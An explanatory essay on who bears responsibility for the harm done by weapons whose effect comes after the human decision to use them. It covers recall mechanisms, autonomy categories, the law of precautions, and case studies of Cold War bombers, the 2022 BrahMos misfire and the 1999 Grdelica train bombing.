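# Human responsibility for weapons with delayed or recallable action as autonomy increases

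## What happens between a human decision and the harm, and who answers for it

Nearly all weapons do their harm some time after a person has decided to use them. The delay is a fraction of a second for a rifle bullet, perhaps a minute for an artillery shell, and an hour or more for a cruise missile, while a landmine can lie in the ground for decades. The facts behind the decision can change during the delay. A person can still call off the attack with some weapons but not others, and some weapons pick out their own targets after launch. Lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree about who is responsible for the results, and states have argued in United Nations talks since 2013 about weapons that choose their own targets.

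The decision-to-effect interval is the time between the last human decision an attack needs and the harm the attack causes. The philosopher Kate Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses an archer to explain why it matters. An expert archer sets up the shot, feels the wind changing and shoots during a lull. A novice may want the bullseye just as much but shoots rashly and lacks the skill to hit it, so on Devitt's account the novice is not in control. Neither archer can change the arrow's path after releasing it, so the expert's control depends entirely on what she knew and did beforehand, including how well she predicted the wind. Devitt concludes that control over a projectile depends on the time from decision to outcome and on the uncertainties that could affect the outcome during that time.

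An arrow with stabilisers that steer it back to the path the archer chose still carries out a human intention, even though nobody controls it in flight. Devitt places the Tomahawk cruise missile in this category, along with loitering munitions (expendable aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before they attack) when they hold to a target that a person selected. Stabilisers can correct for wind, but they cannot save a child who walks into the targeted building. Devitt writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because the attacker acted on the best knowledge available. That excuse assumes that the attacker could not have foreseen the child and that nobody could have stopped the shot once she appeared. A long flight makes it harder to claim that a change was unforeseeable, and a working radio link may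 mean that somebody could have stopped the shot.

### Four things that vary separately

People who discuss delayed weapons often conflate four things: how long the delay is, whether the target is fixed at launch, whether a person can still see the target, and whether a person can still stop the attack. Four familiar weapons show that these are largely independent of one another.

| Weapon | Interval | Target fixed at launch? | Can a person still see the target? | Can a person still stop the attack? |
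|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Seconds to a few minutes | Yes, a place | Sometimes, through a forward observer | No |
| Land-attack cruise missile | Minutes to hours | Yes, usually a place | Only if an aircraft, satellite or camera is watching | Only if the model accepts orders in flight |
| Mine | Hours to decades | No, whatever sets it off | Seldom | Yes, by disarming it, if someone can find it |
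| Searching drone | Minutes to hours | No, anything that matches a description | Only while its video link works | Only while its command link works |

The shell and the cruise missile are fixed-target weapons because a person specified the target or the place before launch. The drone is a searching weapon, which looks for anything matching a target description after launch and attacks what it finds. A mine's trigger works as a very crude target description, such as anything heavy enough to press the plate, though the mine does not search.

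A weapon's last point of intervention is the latest moment at which a person can still stop, divert or disarm it. A recall is any human act after launch or release that cancels the attack. For a shell, the last point of intervention is the moment of firing, even though the shell lands soon afterward. For a mine, it may come thirty years after a soldier laid it. The person who can see the target may also not be able to stop the weapon, or the reverse. A forward observer can watch a bus pull up beside the target and have no way to call back the shell, while a crew that could divert a missile but cannot see the target has no reason to divert it.

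Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, measure the delay in their legal analysis *Out of the Loop* from the last time a human programmed an autonomous weapon, which need not be at launch. They argue that a longer delay increases the risk of results the commander did not anticipate and generally makes the decision to use the weapon less reasonable. They give the example of a weapon programmed from a study of daily life in a target area where people have since changed their habits. If operators can adjust the weapon by radio, each adjustment brings it up to date. Under water or amid heavy jamming, the last chance to adjust it will most likely be at launch.

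The same reasoning about stale information applies to a cruise missile. When a weapon has a fixed target, the use of the building or the people around it may change. A weapon that searches for its target adds uncertainty about which object it will attack.

### Why a long interval is not autonomy

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though official definitions differ in detail. Weapons are usually sorted by autonomy according to the person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human off the loop, nobody can approve or override its attacks after activation. Schmitt and Thurnher trace a version of this scheme to the campaign group Human Rights Watch,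 which in 2012 used "out of the loop" for the last category. They match the three categories to the US Defense Department's terms "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous".

These labels describe who picks the target, not whether anyone can recall the weapon. A "fire and forget" missile locks onto a target that the pilot has identified and then attacks without human involvement. Schmitt and Thurnher class it as semi-autonomous, which puts a human "in the loop", even though the pilot may have no means of stopping it after release.

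A long flight doesn't make a weapon autonomous. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. It may fly for hours, but if a planner gave it the coordinates of a bunker, it doesn't select its target. The automatic gun that warships carry against incoming missiles does select its targets, firing at objects whose speed and altitude fit limits the crew has set. The gun is equally autonomous whether the crew switches it to automatic seconds before it fires, as the missiles appear, or leaves it on all night and it fires hours later.

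Autonomy tends to lengthen the interval between a human decision and the harm, and it also changes what triggers the weapon. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out that the surroundings partly trigger an autonomous weapon, when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile. People therefore make part of the decision to use force earlier than with older weapons, based on assumptions about future circumstances. Those who configure and deploy the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

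This shifts the locus of human control, meaning the person who makes the decision that settles what will be hit and the moment they make it. For the cruise missile, that person is whoever chose the bunker, but nobody chose the particular truck that a searching weapon hits. The nearest human decisions are the choices of a target description, an area and a time, and designers, planners and operators may each have made some of them. Schmitt and Thurnher call the phrase "out of the loop" somewhat misleading because a person still sets the thresholds and a commander still orders the weapon into a particular battle. That description seems right, but it is disputed whether such general decisions are enough to make someone responsible for the truck.

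### What the law requires during the interval

The law of war deals with the interval between decision and harm mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article sets a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, then lists precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). The article also requires attackers to warn civilians where circumstances permit and, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

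Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, a clause-by-clause reading, that if time passes between planning and attack, attackers have to update their information in case the nature of the target has changed. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, likewise holds that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available and look for more information when in doubt, but they are not required to be right. Quéguiner considers a bombing raid on mere suspicion a violation.

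Once an attack has been decided on, Article 57(2)(b) requires it to be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but this clause does not specify who must act. Quéguiner reads it as binding on people at every level, above all those carrying out the attack, who may learn things that the planners could not have known. If a tank driver with orders to shell a bridge sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it, he must at least suspend fire and ask for confirmation, and he can't avoid responsibility by citing his orders.

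Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia show how the duty applies before and after a weapon is released. On 14 April, after a series of attacks on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes while a slower aircraft inspected the convoy, and they called off all further attacks when it reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners may still be liable, because the doubts should have arisen before the first strikes. In the other incident, which NATO described at a press briefing that month, a pilot had already released his weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods.

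He would have had no such choice with an unguided bomb, and the law would not have blamed him for that. The legal test is what was "feasible", which states have defined as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances ruling at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher treat this as a test of reasonableness, under which an attacker must accept extra risk to spare civilians only where a reasonable attacker in the same position would. What is feasible therefore depends on the attacker's equipment. Quéguiner argues that no state has to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but that a state which has them must use them wherever that is practically possible.

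An attacker's duties grow as recall technology improves. Once a missile carries a working link, diverting it becomes practically possible, so the duty to cancel an attack continues during the flight. The duty to choose the less harmful means may also require an attacker who has both recallable and non-recallable missiles available to use the recallable one if it does the military job equally well. But a link is of little use under Article 57(2)(b) unless someone can also learn that the target has changed.

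This could reward armies for buying weapons that nobody can call back. Quéguiner reports a similar objection about precision weapons, that a duty to use them would discourage states from developing them, and he answers that armies want precision for military reasons anyway. His answer is weaker for radio links. Armies want to redirect missiles in flight, but Schmitt and Thurnher also note that an enemy can jam a link or attack it through its software, which gives a commander a legitimate military reason to do without one.

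Some states, including the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Schmitt and Thurnher, who write from the American side, accept that Article 57 reflects custom. According to the ICRC's casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist both in Protocol I and in customary law, which covers international and civil wars. Lawyers disagree about some points of custom, such as whether it includes the Protocol's presumption that a normally civilian building is civilian in case of doubt.

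### Who answers for the harm

Suppose that Devitt's child dies in a building that the planners took for a barracks. "Who is responsible?" can then mean several things.

Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if their act or failure to act made a difference to it, whether or not they were at fault. In a missile strike on a building, the analyst who labelled the building, the planner who chose it as the target and the officer who launched the missile are all causally responsible, as is anyone who could have diverted the missile and did not.

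Devitt reports a proposal to tie moral responsibility to "guidance control", a notion from the philosophy of free will. A person has guidance control over an action if she can think it through beforehand, can understand the ethical considerations and change course because of them, and uses her own judgment, free of coercion or manipulation. An officer who types in coordinates from a list, without the time or information to question them, barely meets these conditions, though the planner who wrote the list may meet them fully.

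Bo and colleagues list what a criminal court usually needs to establish the war crime of unlawful attack: conduct by a human being (a machine cannot be a defendant), a serious violation such as making civilians the object of attack, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised form of involvement such as committing, ordering or assisting. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must also have caused death or injury. The prosecutor therefore has to prove the causal link, which is harder when nobody can reconstruct how the software worked. By contrast, the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack at civilians whether or not it causes death or injury.

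Most cases of delayed harm would depend on the accused's state of mind. The Protocol requires that the accused acted "wilfully", and the Rome Statute requires that they acted "intentionally". A person who means to hit civilians has intent. Launching an attack with the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian harm can also be enough for a conviction. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, and lawyers dispute whether it suffices for a war crime. The dispute matters here because a person who releases a weapon based on old information, or a searching weapon into a busy area, will seldom want to kill civilians but may well know that it could happen. Bo and colleagues also note that international law has not made failure to take precautions a crime in itself. If the planners neglected to check whether the barracks was still in military use, they may have broken Article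 57 without committing a war crime.

Command responsibility makes a leader criminally liable for the war crimes of subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so a commander whose searching drone kills the child is not liable under this doctrine unless a human subordinate committed one.

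State responsibility has the lowest threshold. It requires an act or omission that breaches one of the state's international obligations and is attributable to the state, as the conduct of its armed forces is. The general rules do not require fault or damage, although a particular obligation may. Nobody has to identify a single culprit, because the breach can result from the work of many people at different stages. A private software developer's conduct counts as the state's only if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. But if the state fields the developer's weapon without a proper legal review, the state is responsible for that failure.

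According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible under Article 57 for negligence, but not for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. A state can therefore owe reparation for the child's death even when no court could convict anyone. Some writers say that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but seemingly no person can fairly be held responsible for it. A payment by the state would not close this gap, because the complaint is that no person answers for the death.

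## Bombers that can be recalled and missiles that cannot

Nuclear forces clearly show the difference between weapons that can be recalled and weapons that can't, because the same government sends both against targets chosen in advance. During the Cold War, a US bomber needed hours to reach the Soviet Union and could turn back on the way, while a ballistic missile needed less than an hour and nobody could call it back after launch.

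### Bombers that turn back unless ordered on

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground before anyone had decided to use them. It wanted to launch them at the first warning, but the warning might be false. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret 1958 paper since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes a procedure for this problem called "Fail Safe". Before takeoff, crews learned the point on their route where they had to turn for home unless they had received a "go" word. In tests the word had reached 95% of the aircraft. The chief of staff was confident enough to order Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

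According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an account from the period, a crew that received the order had to check it with base command and take it through several cross-checks before flying on. The Air Force applied the same principle, under the name "positive control", to bombers already aloft. From September to December 1958, in an exercise called Head Start, B-52s from a base in Maine kept up a continuous nuclear-armed patrol over Canada and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, such aircraft stayed in their orbits under positive control until a "go-code" sent them towards Soviet territory.

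Positive control is safer than an ordinary recall because crews turn back if the radio fails and they receive no order to attack. Under an ordinary recall, bombers attack unless someone calls them back, so a broken or jammed radio would lead them to drop their bombs. The military disadvantage of positive control is that, at the 1958 test rate, about one bomber in twenty would have turned back in a real war because the order to attack didn't reach it.

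The rule also makes the "go" order the decision that counts, because takeoff does not commit anyone to an attack. The order is the last human decision the attack needs, and it is made later and with better information. The decision-to-effect interval therefore starts at the order and is shorter than the flight. Planners had already picked the targets, but whoever gives the order decides that the bombers will hit them.

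### Why ballistic missiles have no recall

The 1958 memorandum also explained why the Air Force could not treat missiles this way. Future warning radars would pick up false targets, and the chief of staff did not want to answer a false alarm with missiles that "could not be turned back". A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts, so it cannot fly back and could only be stopped by disarming or destroying it.

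There is little time for that. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) puts the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 20 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner, while nuclear-armed cruise missiles take hours.

The United States has put its safeguards before the launch. One is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. An article in War on the Rocks describes the whole American system as focused on preventing use before the president has authorised it, and another, from the Arms Control Association, stresses that the Air Force requires software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, describes a system built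 to carry out a launch order fast, with the order going from the president through the Pentagon's war room straight to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. These descriptions are compatible, because the locks guard against people who act without the president, while Blair worries about a president who orders a launch. In either case, no one can stop a missile after it has been launched.

### Proposals for a destruct command

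A range safety officer watches each missile test flight and can destroy the missile by pressing a button. In one test of the Trident II, a submarine missile, the officer came within seconds of doing so. Armed missiles carry no destruct device. Frankel, who had already argued for one in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988), thought its absence conflicted with the Accidents Agreement of 1971. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to "immediately make every effort" to render harmless or destroy any of their nuclear weapons involved in an accident. This requires little of a state that has built no means of disabling or destroying a missile in flight, and Frankel, after searching archives and asking former senior officials, found no sign that the US government had even studied how to do so.

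His system has five steps:

1. Sensors at the silo, or the satellites that watch for enemy launches, detect that a missile has left.
2. The news goes to a control centre.
3. Someone decides whether to abort.
4. The centre sends a coded signal to the missile by satellite. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be enough.
5. The government tells the target country what has happened, with the missile's time, position and path.

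The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead silently, but Frankel argues against relying on this alone because the other side would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. He prefers to destroy the missile in space, where the target country can observe the explosion. A cruise missile is simpler to deal with because its computer could disarm the warhead, steer the missile towards empty ocean and make it climb until radar can detect it.

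Frankel also argues that the power to destroy a launched missile must lie with those who may order a launch, since only they can define what an unauthorised launch is. If they delegate one power, they must delegate the other with it. At lower levels, different people should handle launching and destroying. As things stood, he observed, a submarine commander had no further responsibility for a missile once it was launched, whereas a destruct command would leave somebody responsible for it for another 20 minutes.

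The military objected that an enemy might learn the code. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, writes that Strategic Air Command refused to put the test missiles' destruct mechanism on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would find a way to detonate them all in flight. General Power, who led the command, warned that people who knew the mechanism could "dud" the weapon. Deterrence could weaken well before any war, because an enemy who thinks he can disable a retaliatory strike has less reason to fear it.

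Guessing the code is easy to rule out. Frankel proposes a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about four billion possible values, and a receiver that accepts only a limited number of tries. Even 100 tries would give an enemy a chance of roughly one in 43 million. Theft is harder to rule out, and Frankel concedes that the risk of espionage cannot be reduced to zero. He would split the codes between separate sites so that a spy at one could not disarm the whole force. He would also add a second code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism, to be sent once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack. That answers the fear of a mass "dud" fairly well, but it gives up the recall. A president who used the second code and then learned of a mistake would be unable to stop the missiles, as he is today.

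Retired submarine commanders objected that the device would make their weapons more complex and less reliable, and Frankel has a weaker answer to this objection.

A last dispute is whether being able to recall missiles would make leaders readier to launch them. Some nuclear strategists favour "launch on warning", which means firing missiles before the enemy's arrive. Frankel argues that a destruct command would make this threat more believable, and so a better deterrent, because leaders could use the flight time to find out whether the warning was real. The same reasoning suggests that a president might "play chicken", launching as a bluff in the hope of aborting later. Frankel replies that forty years of nuclear history make this unlikely, but that is weak evidence, since no president in those years could have aborted a missile. The bombers are a better guide, and they suggest that recall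 does make leaders readier to launch. The Air Force was willing to launch them automatically because they would turn back if they heard nothing from their base. The same readiness would be far more dangerous with missiles, because a missile that failed to receive the destruct signal would explode on a city.

### The BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022

At about 7 p.m. on 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed with Russia, during an inspection, and it came down in Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistani radar picked up the missile 104 km inside India. It flew southwest, turned northwest, crossed the border about three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, 6 minutes and 46 seconds after it was first detected.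 The full flight was probably longer, because Indian officials placed the launch near Ambala, some 175 km from the first radar contact. At the reported speeds, that distance would add roughly three to five minutes.

Nobody was hurt, but DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reports damage to a wall in a residential area. According to Dawn (2022), Pakistani officers told the press that the missile was unarmed but had flown at 40,000 feet while airliners in the area were flying between 35,000 and 42,000 feet.

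The Federation of American Scientists found no sign that the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and concluded that India could not abort it in flight. India could still have taken Frankel's fifth step, telling the other country. The two governments have military hotlines, but Pakistani officials said that India did not use them. Pakistan tracked the missile but did not try to shoot it down, and its officers explained that different measures apply in peacetime. Its air force then reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases on alert. India said nothing in public for two days. A lawyer for the Indian government later told a court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

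On 12 March Pakistan's government published a list of questions, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). The government asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed, whether India keeps missiles primed for launch during routine maintenance, and why India had not told Pakistan at once. It also demanded a joint investigation.

India changed its explanation for the accidental launch. The defence ministry first blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Four days later the defence minister assured parliament that the missile system was very reliable and said that procedures were under review (Rediff, 2022). In August the Air Force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures,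 and the government dismissed them. One was the commanding officer of the BrahMos unit, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists had pointed out in the spring that India had a commercial reason to prefer human error to a fault in the missile, because it had just sold the BrahMos to the Philippines for $375 million. This is a reason to be cautious about the official account, though it doesn't make it false.

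### How blame settled on the launch crew

More details came out because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In its reply, reported by The Economic Times, the Air Force traced the launch to the "combat connectors" that join each missile to a junction box. The inquiry found that the convoy commander had failed to make sure they were disconnected before the launch vehicle moved out with its convoy. The Air Force also blamed the combat crew, who it said knew that the connectors were attached but did not prevent the launcher's commander "from committing an unsafe act", as quoted in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

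Sharma replied that he was an engineering officer trained for maintenance, not operations. According to NDTV (2023), he argued in his petition that no rule had prohibited live weapons in simulated exercises and that the Air Force issued a new procedure to close the gap on 25 April 2022, less than seven weeks after the launch. He accused headquarters of having "localized" liability to the squadron to hide a policy failure. In a later filing, which The Week also covered, he said that the old procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect the connectors after a health check, and that nobody told him when the exercise changed from one missile to three. He also alleged that an air commodore and a squadron leader had overridden on-screen warnings, including a conspicuous red one about firing a live weapon. The Air Force called the charges against the air commodore baseless and said that he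 was not responsible for the unit's operations. It added that Sharma had been inside the launch vehicle and watched it happen.

Both sides agree that the last chance to intervene was inside that vehicle, but they disagree about who there had a duty to act and whether headquarters had set the crew up to fail. If the petition describes the new procedure correctly, it is good evidence that the old one was incomplete, but that would not excuse anyone who saw a red warning and carried on.

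No trial has tested these claims. The government ended the officers' service under the "President's pleasure" doctrine, which does not require a court martial, and the Air Force told the court that it had not done this for 23 years. Swarajya reported that it considered a court martial "inexpedient" because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the firing. Secrecy about a missile is a legitimate concern, but it also kept the evidence from being argued before judges. On 7 April 2025 the Delhi High Court noted in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) that neither side had filed written submissions, and postponed the case until September.

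India's stated reasons for the dismissals all concern what officers did or failed to do before the launch. They do not mention the people who specified, bought and fielded a missile with no apparent means of stopping it. Those people may have had good reasons, since a destruct command on a conventional missile also gives an enemy something to attack, but their choice meant that a mistake in the launch vehicle could not be undone. The findings also did not address the two days of silence. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was covering up systemic faults "beneath the veneer of individual human error". Pakistan had its own interest in that reading, but its question about self-destruction was fair, and the ministry complained that India had evaded its queries. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives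 Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* concludes that the incident produced no institutional change between the two countries.

### How much a recall is worth: an illustrative model

A simple model shows roughly how much a recall would help in the more common case, where a crew fires intentionally and the target changes during the flight. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

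Suppose events that would make the attack wrong, such as a bus of civilians arriving at the target, occur at random at a rate of r per hour. The chance of at least one during a flight of T hours is 1 − e^(−rT). For a one-hour flight and an average of one event every five hours (r = 0.2), the chance is 18.1%.

Now suppose the missile can be recalled until 5 minutes before impact. The probability of a change in the first 55 minutes is 16.8%. For such a change to lead to a recall, someone has to see it (probability 0.5), the link has to work (0.9), and a person with authority has to act in time (0.8). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.36, so the ability to recall the missile reduces the risk by 0.36 × 16.8%, or about 6 percentage points, to about 12%.

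| Assumption | Risk removed (percentage points) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | 0 | 18.1% |
| Recall as described | 6.0 | 12.1% |
| Link always works | 6.7 | 11.4% |
| Someone always acts | 7.5 | 10.6% |
| Change is always seen | 12.1 | 6.1% |
| All three always succeed | 16.8 | 1.4% |

With these numbers, a perfect radio link hardly helps, while a perfect view of the target halves the remaining risk.

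An accidental launch is different because the attack is wrong from the start, and nobody has to watch the target to know it. If the crew notices at once, a recall depends only on the link and the decision, and the same figures give it a 72% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8). For the BrahMos, the chance of a working link was apparently zero, so a recall would have failed however alert the crew was. Even if a recall had been possible until 5 minutes before impact, a flight of 6 minutes and 46 seconds would have left the crew only 1 minute and 46 seconds to use it.

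Suppose the missile on the one-hour flight in the model follows the bombers' rule and turns away unless it receives a confirmation 5 minutes before impact. The person who would have recalled it now withholds the confirmation instead. Link failures then stop attacks, and the remaining risk falls from 12.1% to 10.3%. The same failures also cancel one in ten of the attacks on targets that have not changed, and a commander would probably notice these cancellations sooner than the reduction in risk.

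## The Grdelica train, 1999: a missile steered until impact

At about 11:40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft fired a guided weapon at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. The weapon hit a passenger train crossing the bridge. The crew then fired a second weapon at the bridge, and it also hit the train. The crew had a picture from each weapon and a radio link to it, whereas the officers who launched the BrahMos by accident could do nothing once it had left.

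Estimates of the death toll vary. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) reported at least 10 deaths. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) gives a figure of at least 12, and Human Rights Watch (2000) gives 20.

### What the crew could see and steer

NATO refused to name the weapon, but officials in Washington told the New York Times that an F-15E had fired an AGM-130. The tribunal's committee described the weapons as laser-guided, but it also quoted the US deputy defence secretary, who spoke of "electro-optically guided bombs". That term means bombs that home in by camera, which fits the AGM-130 better.

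The AGM-130 is a 2,000-pound bomb with wings, a rocket motor and a television or infrared camera in its nose. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile*, a two-way data link sends the camera's picture to the aircraft and carries steering commands back from the weapons systems officer, the second member of the F-15E's crew. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of 15 to 40 nautical miles (28 to 74 km), so the crew can stay clear of air defences and need never see the target directly. The weapon first flies towards preset coordinates. When the target appears on camera, the officer chooses an aim point, and about 15 seconds before impact he either locks the camera onto that point or steers by hand until impact.

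General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave no flight time when he explained the attack to the press. *New AGM-130 earns flawless results*, an Air Force news release (Goolsby, 1998), gives a typical flight time of perhaps two minutes or more. The decision-to-effect interval is much shorter. Planners had already chosen the bridge, but the interval starts only when the officer settles the aim point on it, just as it started for the bombers only with the "go" order.

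### How many seconds the crew had

Clark told reporters on 13 April that the pilot had been staring at his aim point on a screen about five inches across. "With less than a second to go", he saw a flash of movement, which was the train. Clark said the pilot could not "dump" the bomb because it was locked onto the bridge. A lack of time would explain this, and Clark played the weapon's video to show how suddenly the train had appeared. The lock alone doesn't explain it, since the Air Force says an officer can adjust the aim of a locked AGM-130 by hand.

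In January 2000 the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau reported that this video had run at three times its real speed. The speed mattered because, according to The Irish Times' *NATO accused of subterfuge*, NATO had argued that the train was moving too fast for anyone to change the missiles' path in time.

Officials admitted the error but explained it in different ways. NATO's spokesman Jamie Shea told Amnesty that analysts had so much tape to review that they viewed it speeded up. A spokesman for NATO's military headquarters blamed a software error, and the Pentagon said that converting the footage had accelerated it, as reported in CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*. NATO had learned of the mistake in October 1999 and then confirmed it, but the US Air Force saw "no reason" to announce it. Officials therefore left a misleading video uncorrected for about three months after they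 knew about it, though this doesn't prove that Clark meant to deceive anyone in April.

The dispute is about how long the crew had to divert the missile after the train came into view. The Pentagon insisted that the basic facts stood because the crew could not have diverted it before then, which is true but does not settle the dispute. Clark had spoken to the team at Aviano, the base in Italy, so his figure of "less than a second" may have come from people who were there. If he took it from the sped-up tape, the real time was up to three seconds.

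Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical study of the footage, argued that the crew had considerably more time than NATO claimed and that the weapons officer had aimed at the train on purpose. The committee rejected the claim of intent. It found that the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train became visible only while the bomb was in flight. In the last few seconds the aim point dropped by a couple of feet, which would be unlikely if the officer had been tracking the train.

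The committee was willing to assume that Wenz was right about the timing. Even then, it wrote, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, while also trying to keep a fast aircraft flying and safe from attack. It therefore thought it irrelevant whether the pilot or the weapons officer had been in control. It matters somewhat, though, because a weapons officer can guide the bomb while the pilot flies. The AGM-130's test manager told Goolsby that, before an upgrade in 1998, weapons officers "had to basically concentrate on the weapon during its entire time of flight". She added that this could distract them from defending the aircraft, so the officer had other work too, though less than a pilot alone would have had.

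### Steering a weapon to empty ground

A crew that sees civilians at the target can sometimes divert the weapon. With a camera-guided weapon, the officer moves the aim point or takes manual control and steers for a field or a stretch of water. With a laser-guided bomb, the crew moves the laser spot that the bomb follows. Early in the flight of an AGM-130, the officer can also enter the coordinates of a new target. The weapon will probably still explode where it lands, so the crew has to find an empty place within its reach.

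The pilot NATO described that same April had woods to steer his weapon into and enough time to turn it away from a church. An attentive pilot may also notice a church early because it stands still, but a moving train may not enter the camera's view until very late, since the camera covers less ground as the weapon nears its target.

As impact nears, a weapon quickly becomes impossible to divert. To shift its point of impact sideways by a distance d in t seconds, it needs a steady sideways acceleration of roughly 2d/t², so halving the time quadruples the acceleration required. The illustrative figures below assume a miss of 100 metres and ignore any lag in the link or the bomb's fins.

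| Time left for steering | Sideways acceleration needed | Compared with gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 4 m/s² | 0.4 g |
| 5 seconds | 8 m/s² | 0.8 g |
| 3 seconds | 22 m/s² | 2.3 g |
| 1 second | 200 m/s² | 20 g |

If the officer needed two seconds to recognise the train and react, seven seconds' warning would leave him five for steering, and a winged bomb could probably make the turn in that time. Three seconds' warning would leave him one, and a 1.3-tonne bomb could not realistically make the 20 g turn required. If Clark's figure was right, nobody could have saved the train once it appeared. If the crew had close to the 7 or 8 seconds the committee was willing to assume, a very alert officer might have steered the bomb clear, although a 2,000-pound bomb exploding 100 metres away could still have hurt passengers.

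The duty to cancel the attack required only what someone in the officer's position could reasonably see and do in those few seconds. The committee's view of the first missile is therefore defensible even if Wenz was right about the timing. Failing to spot a train within a few seconds is at most negligence, and the committee held that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness.

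Amnesty's strongest criticism of the first missile is that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area before launch to check for trains and then waited for this one to cross. The committee did not answer this in its findings on the train. Elsewhere in its report, it wrote that commanders and aircrew need some discretion over which resources to use, and that a few failures do not show that an army's precautions are generally inadequate. A low pass would also have exposed an aircraft to air defences. But the bridge was a fixed target, and anyone planning to bomb a railway at midday could expect trains. The planners had far more time to consider this than the officer did. NATO (1999) announced that one of its aircraft had attacked another bridge, at Lužane, on the afternoon of 1 May, less than three weeks later. The committee lists 39 civilians killed on a bus there.

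### The second missile

In Clark's account, the pilot fired again knowing that he had hit the train and not the bridge. He believed that he "still had to accomplish his mission", so he circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one from which the train had come. By the time the second bomb got close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the first explosion had pushed the train forward into the new aim point. Clark called this "an uncanny accident".

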